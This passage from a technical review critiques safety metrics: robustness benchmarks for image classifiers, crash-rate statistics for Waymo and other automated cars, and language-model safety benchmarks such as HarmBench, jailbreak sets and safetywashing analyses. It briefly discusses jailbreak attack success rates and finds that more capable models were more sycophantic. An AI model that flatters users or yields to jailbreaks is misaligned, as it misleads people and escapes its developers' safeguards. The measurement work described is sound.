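In their example, the most harmful of three perturbations reduces the confidence that a picture shows a car from 0.91 to 0.69, so the image contributes −0.22. The metric can reveal a weakness before any answer changes, but averaging can hide failures. Suppose one network's confidence in the correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.7 on all of 100 images, and it still classifies them all correctly. Another network's confidence stays the same on 75 images but drops from 0.9 to 0.1 on the other 25, which it then gets wrong. Both networks average −0.2. The list of perturbations may also omit the most harmful one.

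### Noise, weather and new places

Corruption benchmarks test changes that might plausibly occur in photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added noise, blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, and compression errors to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. The software applies these corruptions without searching for the version that would fool the network, so the score describes average rather than worst-case behaviour. The score also gives every corruption a fixed weight, so failures in snow lower it by the same amount whether the network will be used in Oslo or in a city where it never snows.

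Artificial fog is a filter over a clear photograph, so a good score on it might not carry over to real changes. Taori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They ran many image classifiers on artificially altered images and on naturally different ones, such as newly collected photographs and video frames. Classifiers that are more accurate on the original test images tend to do better on the others too, so the researchers measured how far each classifier exceeded the result its original accuracy would predict. If classifiers with 80% accuracy on the original images typically get 68% on the new ones, a classifier that gets 80% and 74% has 6 percentage points of extra robustness.

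By this measure, robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped more, though not always. Hendrycks and colleagues partly disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They found that training with artificial alterations helped with some real changes, such as texture and blur, but not with others, such as geography. No method they tested helped consistently. A corruption score is therefore not a general measure of robustness, though it may be informative about real changes that resemble the artificial ones.

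In one of the competition's benchmarks, accuracy depended on which country the traffic signs came from. Its designers trained networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs of the same kinds. One network was right on 96.45% of the German signs, 88.17% of the Belgian and 81.50% of the Chinese. A smaller network was slightly less accurate on the German and Belgian signs but more accurate on the Chinese ones, at 83.90%. A tester who ranked the two on German signs alone would therefore have chosen the less accurate one for China.

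Proofs can cover more natural changes if somebody can describe those changes mathematically. In another benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Several programs settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. The proofs cover every image the generative network can produce within the limit, but people may slant their digits in ways the network has not learned.

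### From local robustness to a failure probability

A safety argument needs the probability of failure in use, and robust accuracy does not provide it. An image may have one harmful version among billions, which would almost never occur by chance. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore estimate how common the harmful versions are. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and add up the results:

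Failure probability = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ, summed over all cells i

Here wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and uᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. As with day and night driving, errors count for more in cells where inputs are more common.

The method rests on six assumptions:

- The dataset represents the inputs that the network will meet in use.
- Inputs with different right answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate it.
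- All inputs in a cell smaller than this distance have the same right answer.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
- The estimates of the weights and error rates are independent of one another.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that datasets often contain similar numbers of examples of each class, regardless of how common each class really is. This is perhaps the easiest problem to fix, because estimating the weights requires only unlabelled recordings from normal use.

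The assumption about random guessing causes more trouble. Many cells contain no labelled example, and for these the method takes the network's majority answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the cell counts as free of errors. This may explain why, on a synthetic set of points in a square, the network got 8.0% of the test points wrong but the estimated failure probability was only 0.83%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to the network's robustness. But if the test points represent normal use, the error rate on them is also an estimate of the failure probability, so robustness doesn't adequately explain a nearly tenfold gap.

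The published confidence limits are doubtful as well. For another set of points, the paper gives an estimate of 0.4891% and an upper limit of 0.4899%. But its formula gives an upper limit of about 0.9% when applied to the printed variance. The formula produces the published limit only if the number printed as the variance is a standard deviation.

Images have far too many cells to check. The researchers compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells, and tested image regions from the most frequent ones:

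| | Error on ordinary test images | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting made a large difference for the digits, where errors were concentrated in rare cells, and almost none for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, the digits would take about 20 hours and CIFAR-10 about 43. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of expected inputs and counting the rest as failures. This is suitably cautious, but with 99% coverage the estimate could never fall below 1%, which is far too high for most safety functions.

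Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method and used it to evaluate training for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the training raised the error on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3% but still reduced the estimated failure probability. The training worked less well for a small ground vehicle that detects traffic signs, where mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a system less reliable overall. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy could have missed this.

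### The distance limit and real hazards

Dong and colleagues also did a hazard analysis for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The hazards include collisions and coming too close to the equipment, and one possible cause is the detector mistaking one object for another. In a car, darkness, mud on the lens or an obstacle that half hides a pedestrian can cause similar mistakes, and these conditions change the image far more than the distance limit allows. If the light halves, a pixel value may drop from 200 to 100, a change more than 12 times the usual limit of 8. A sticker on a stop sign also changes pixel values by more than the limit, even if it covers only a few pixels.

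Limits in physical units can have just as little to do with the hazard. One benchmark in the competition concerns movements of an indoor robot's camera on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best programs proved 93 of its 100 properties.

In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) object that testers may waste their budget on harmful inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use, and propose searching for harmful inputs that are likely to occur. This seems right for accidental failures, but rarity is no protection against an attacker who can tamper with the camera's output, because the attacker can choose an input that would almost never arise by chance.

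The best argument for the distance limit is that it lets a tester make thousands of new test cases from one labelled photograph without asking anyone what they show, and gives a verifier an exact statement to prove. The tester can reuse the original label because, in the image collections researchers have examined, pictures of different classes are so far apart that the usual limits are only a third to a seventh of the distance at which the right answer could become doubtful. Real photographs of half-hidden pedestrians at night are better evidence about that hazard, but somebody has to take and label each one.

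## Crash rates and disengagements of automated cars

Detection scores, simulated collisions and robustness figures are indirect measures of the harm that a car does on real roads. Once automated cars drive among the public, anyone with the right records can count that harm and divide it by exposure, the amount of driving in which it could have happened. The resulting rate is relevant to safety without further argument. Death rates are hard to measure this way because deaths are rare, even with human drivers.

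### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose that deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). A clean record rules out a rate with 95% confidence if that rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares automated cars with the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper confidence limit on its death rate down to that level. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

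A single death raises the requirement considerably:

| Deaths | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

A fleet with one death in 275 million miles has an observed rate of 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. But the upper confidence limit is 1.72, so the fleet could still be more dangerous than human drivers.

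A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it must be about 13 times as safe. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

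The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven such distances, but with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give the American death rate in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. A fleet would now have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. However, the national rate is a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

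### Whether old miles still count

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. An update may remove one cause of crashes and introduce another. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, as safety researchers often do with older technologies such as automatic braking. It notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total.

Pooling miles across releases shows how many crashes the service has had compared with human drivers. The older miles are evidence about a new release only if there is reason to believe that it is no worse than its predecessors. Without them, there is much less evidence. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died, those miles alone would give an upper limit of 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the national rate. A statistician could give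 the older miles partial weight, for instance with a beta distribution, but would have to justify the weight.

Changes in the rate of more frequent events can be detected sooner. Comparing the June figures with Waymo's previous release suggests that its cars had about 27 injury crashes in those three months, whereas its human benchmark implies about 161. Three months of driving can therefore reveal an update that causes many more injuries, but not one that doubles the number of deaths.

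### Disengagement reports

For years, the most visible public data on automated cars came from California's disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software returns control to the driver. Companies testing on public roads reported these events and their test mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, so disengagements per mile were easy to compute.

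Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such a rate cannot establish which company's cars are safer. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. The historical reports also left out simulation, private test tracks and some testing outside California, and different rules applied to cars in commercial service. The department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between them.

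A lower disengagement rate can accompany more dangerous testing. Suppose one company tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to take over only to prevent a crash. It has 5 disengagements in 100,000 miles. Another company tests in a busy city centre, tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and has 50 disengagements over the same distance. The first company's rate is ten times lower, although its testing may well be more dangerous. California has adopted rules that extend reporting beyond disengagements, which also makes comparisons over time difficult.

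### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under its Standing General Order. Crashes are more closely related to harm than disengagements are, but the order does not require companies to report mileage. The reports can also be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. Lin and colleagues therefore consider the data useful for spotting incidents but insufficient for comparing risks.

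Crash counts that are not adjusted for mileage make a large fleet look dangerous because it drives more. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems account for most of the crash reports on cars that a human has to supervise.

Researchers can still study the mix of crashes by severity. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) examined 1,477 crashes of automated cars, of which 90.45% caused no injury and 2.17% caused moderate or worse injuries. These shares depend on how many minor incidents companies report. If companies had reported another 1,477 injury-free crashes, the share with moderate or worse injuries would have halved, even though the cars would have been just as dangerous.

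The share of crashes that are of a given type can also mislead, because it can be higher even when the rate per mile is lower. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 169 of them front-to-rear. Waymo had about 183, of which 88 were front-to-rear. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up 48% of Waymo's total, compared with 17% for human drivers, although Waymo's rate per mile for this type was almost 50% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the crash mix for all companies that file federal reports, so it makes no claim about rates.

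### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The third source of data combines crashes with miles and a human benchmark. Waymo publishes such a comparison, using its federal crash reports and its own mileage. These are its results up to June 2026, for all five cities together:

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
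|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the published reductions. They include all crashes, regardless of fault. The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution for each count and assume the benchmark is exact, so they reflect random variation in the counts but not errors in the benchmark.

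The reduction in serious crashes is large, but it is based on only three events. It may also change, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and lists a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication.

Results for single cities need even more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no better than human drivers would almost certainly have had at least one. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9, so such a fleet would have had a 15% chance of having none. In June, when the published mileage was lower, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gave the expected number for Atlanta, then roughly 1.2, which is more informative than the percentage.

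The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, where human drivers would have had 13, which is not a significant difference.

Waymo's cars often drive empty, which may explain part of the reduction in injuries, but probably only a little of it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes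 that injured someone, which would be unlikely if empty cars explained much of the reduction.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use. It excludes freeways, so the results say nothing about how safely its cars drive on them. Four further choices affect the benchmark:

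- Unreported crashes: NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for this, but leaves the other two benchmarks uncorrected. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes drops from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%.
- City: the injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that exactly matched local drivers would therefore seem more than three times as dangerous in San Francisco.
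- Location within the city: Waymo weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that first tested in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the benchmark for the areas it served was over 30% above that average. A fixed county benchmark would have flattered the early cars and penalised the later ones.
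- Kind of driver: the benchmark covers everybody on the road, including drunk and tired drivers and those in old cars. This suits the question of how Waymo changes present traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, and nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo also concedes that it cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark for injuries in San Francisco dropped from 7.25 to 6.71 between the March and June figures, so the percentage reduction can change without any change in the cars.

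Waymo (2026) wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This number is the difference between 1,024 expected and 183 actual injury crashes. About 330 of the 841 come from the correction for unreported crashes, so the number may be a reasonable estimate but is not a minimum.

Another common mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Companies count the crashed vehicles in their own automated fleets, so the human figure must also count vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls a rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles comparable to about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers.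 That human figure counts crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The paper does warn of other mismatches, such as counting near misses and using California mileage for incidents from several places.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from universities, insurers and companies tried to standardise these choices in *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). The paper makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) studies, which compare automated cars with a benchmark after deployment.

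The required steps include dealing with differences in crash reporting, matching the units, naming all data sources and discussing the study's limits. Researchers should choose methods that are more likely to understate the safety of automated cars than to overstate it. Adjusting for differences in driving conditions is only "recommended", perhaps because the necessary mileage data often do not exist. The San Francisco example suggests, however, that this adjustment can matter a great deal.

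The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. A fleet that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash has halved its crash rate, but one that goes from 750,000 to 1,000,000, the same gain in miles, has cut its rate by only a quarter.

Even a study that follows the whole checklist applies only to the system, roads and period it covers. Lin and colleagues consider matched studies the strongest of the three sources for comparisons, but note that the company that runs the fleet has both the best data and an interest in the result. Four of the checklist's authors worked for Waymo and two for its former competitor Cruise.

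### Independent checks and other companies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. This left 736 crashes on public roads, of which they kept the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

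Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. There is further uncertainty because the researchers had to judge which crashes were likely to be reported. They counted a crash as unlikely to be reported if somebody complained of pain but left the scene, for example. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 of its crashes.

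IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes and a longer period. The gap suggests that the size of the benefit there depends heavily on which crashes one counts and how one builds the benchmark.

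The study relies on Waymo for mileage, which only the company can supply, but not for judgements about crashes. Its lead author, Eric Teoh, also co-wrote the RAVE checklist. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

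No such comparison is possible for other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox and 10 for all the rest. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a poor one over 1 million.

### Minor crashes and near misses as stand-ins for deaths

Because deaths are so rare, evaluators may try to infer the risk of death from more frequent events. At the benchmark rates, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death, so injury crashes give a statistically significant result much sooner. Minor and severe crashes also share some causes, such as braking too late.

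Waymo's record gives this method some support. Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that, over the first 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were 55% lower and injury crashes 80% lower. The corresponding reductions from IIHS are 68% and 81%, and Waymo's latest figures show reductions of 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries or deaths. In each comparison, the reduction in less severe crashes correctly indicated a reduction in more severe ones but understated its size. But all three comparisons cover only Waymo, and the 95% is based on three crashes.

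Scanlon and colleagues warn that a given reduction in minor crashes does not imply the same reduction in severe ones, because their causes differ. Suppose human drivers have 377 injury crashes and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would halve both rates, except that its detector fails to recognize a rare kind of obstacle. This causes two more full-speed crashes over the same distance, each of which kills one person. Injury crashes still fall by about half, to about 190, but deaths rise to 2.6, more than twice the human rate. In a study of injury crashes, the two fatal crashes would be counted, but the rise in deaths could easily go unnoticed.

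Waymo points out that its software rules out speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence about human errors but much weaker evidence about errors that only a machine would make, since crashes between human drivers contain few examples of them.

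Near misses are even more frequent, but their count depends on the time to collision chosen as the threshold. Researchers also need human drivers' near misses for comparison, and police records do not include them.

Another approach is to weight each crash by its estimated probability of causing an injury. The usual basis is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact:

Expected injuries = Σ p(delta-v), summed over all crashes

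Adding up p across crashes uses more information than counting actual injuries, which also depend on who happened to be sitting where. But the curves for p tend to overestimate the risk of very light impacts. If a curve gives each of 1,000 light bumps a 0.2% chance of injury when the true chance is close to zero, the total will include about two injuries that never happened. This matters for automated fleets because 41% of the collisions in Waymo's federal reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, had a delta-v below 1 mile per hour. Researchers can leave out crashes below a minimum delta-v, but they need to apply the same limit to human drivers' crashes, and Waymo says that reliable human figures for such light impacts do not yet exist.

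## Safety benchmarks for language models

When a robotaxi injures someone, there is usually a police report. A chatbot that helps a fraudster usually leaves no public record, so developers and regulators mostly judge language models by safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark consists of a list of prompts, a judge that labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and a rate:

Unsafe rate = answers labelled unsafe ÷ all answers

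A safety benchmark can report the share of a model's answers that a judge labels unsafe. If 60 of 400 answers are labeled unsafe, the rate is 15%. Most of the prompts are requests that a model ought to refuse, such as for help with fraud. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, but it is often another language model, called a judging model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that benchmarks generally equate safety with refusal, although some newer work also gives credit for a helpful explanation of why the model can't comply. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 143 of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, or 68%, test only single question-and-answer exchanges, whereas real conversations are often much longer.

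### The same answers under five judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks apart and recombined them. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies. The researchers gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open-source models, then scored every answer with all five scoring methods. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

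| Scoring method | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The answers were identical in every row. ForbiddenQuestions' own judge labels almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's judge checks for specific harmful details. Across all combinations, changing the scoring method moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099). This pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

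A stricter judge would matter little if it raised every model's rate equally, because the ranking would stay the same. The ranking was fairly stable for the safest and least safe models but not for those in the middle, where one model adapted for finance spanned nine rank positions. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Their average rank correlation with one another was 0.84 for fraud alone but only 0.29 for privacy. A buyer who wants a model that protects privacy could therefore reach a different conclusion with each benchmark.

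### Extracting a capability score

A benchmark can have a good judge and still measure mainly how able a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models and, separately, on 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They first collected each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each benchmark they subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, which gives standardised results z₁ to z₁₂. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights w₁ to w₁₂ (with squares adding up to 1) for which the weighted sum varies most between models:

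Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

With equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on all 12 benchmarks would score about 3.5. The chat models scored between −7.56 and 4.85. This score accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after turning every benchmark so that higher means safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

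| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulation | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
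| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely correlated with capability. More capable models were also more sycophantic and contained more information that could help someone build weapons.

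A benchmark's name does not reliably show which group it belongs to. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about a passage. The correlation was −0.37 on questions that the passage leaves open and 0.77 on questions that it answers. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a control, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results on them as evidence of safety. Among calibration measures, the Brier score, which depends on refinement as well as calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, whereas a root-mean-square version of the calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

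The smaller correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 would run from about −0.6 to 0.1 even if the 26 models were independent, but eight of them are different sizes of the same model, Qwen-1.5.

### The argument about safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their argument has roughly these steps:

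1. Developers make models more capable anyway, largely by using more computing power and data.
2. If scores on a safety benchmark closely follow capability, they will rise along with it even if nobody works on safety.
3. A rise on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that any safety work succeeded.
4. Safety research should bring improvements that would not have happened anyway.
5. So developers should not advertise such rises as progress on safety, and researchers should design benchmarks on which capability alone brings no gain.

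The second step is the most doubtful, because a correlation among existing models does not establish causation. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may also have had more safety training. The results for base models partly answer this objection, because their TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability even though they had not been trained as assistants.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effect. If three increasingly capable models score 90.1, 90.2 and 90.3 on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 1, even though the score hardly rises with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most open to abuse when the correlation is high and the score also rises steeply with capability.

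A different reply is that all five steps can be true without making the benchmark invalid. Suppose a benchmark counts dangerous mistakes in medical advice. One model makes them in 12% of its answers and a more capable one in 3%, purely because it knows more medicine. The benchmark will correlate strongly with capability, but patients will still be safer with the second model. Similarly, nobody rejects average precision as a metric for pedestrian detectors just because better detectors score higher.

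Ren and colleagues largely concede this. They write that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They infer that researchers should work on problems that will not go away as models grow. This is good advice for research funders, but a buyer or regulator needs to know whether a model has the property, regardless of how it came to have it.

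The reply depends on the benchmark measuring the property. A capable model might do well on TruthfulQA because it avoids falsehoods or because it is better at multiple-choice questions, and the correlation with capability is the same in both cases. An improvement in one property also doesn't reduce the total risk if others get worse, as the weapons results show. A low correlation isn't a merit in itself either, since a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

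### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mixed results, partly because the results depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and classifies each record as safe or unsafe. Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.16. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so correlations from small samples may be unreliable.

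F1 also turned out to be a poor choice of headline metric. Of R-Judge's records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Two studies included more recent models. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.4, so the true correlation could be positive or negative. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general test in the same language (a correlation of −0.47). After the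 researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model that was unusually good at Spanish, for instance, was not unusually safe in it. In staged tests of agents, *PropensityBench* (2025) also found little relation between capability and harmful conduct.

None of these four studies repeats the original method, with its 12 capability benchmarks, on models from 2026. The correlations from 2024 may therefore no longer hold, and developers who cite a safety benchmark would have to measure its correlation again.

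A more immediate problem is that many benchmarks have become too easy for current models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public suite that combines several benchmarks into one score. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Only the scores on the fourth, HarmBench, still varied enough to analyse, with a pass rate of 67%.

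The researchers then tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. They analyzed the results of 81 language models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. Three ability scores per model predicted held-out results clearly better than one, which suggests that refusal is not a single ability. The three scores were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

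HarmBench combines three kinds of item into one score. Of the 398 items in the analysis, 199 are direct requests and 100 concern copyright. A model that reproduces every copyrighted text but refuses everything else passes 298 items, or 75%. A model gets the same score if it complies with 100 direct requests, including some about chemical or biological harm, and refuses the rest.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the same method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. Tests this short would be much cheaper to run, but they would have any flaws that the full benchmarks have.

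### Undefined concepts and missing margins of error

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review covers all subjects, including reasoning and programming, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness.

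About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were meant to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, which implies that only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues name "harmlessness" as a typical contested concept. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a judge labels 10 of one model's 100 answers unsafe and 16 of another's 100. The second model's unsafe rate is 60% higher, but if both models were equally safe and all answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

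The review's percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Comparing attack success rates

Many safety benchmarks add jailbreaks or other attacks. The usual metric is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = harmful requests for which the attack succeeded ÷ all harmful requests tried

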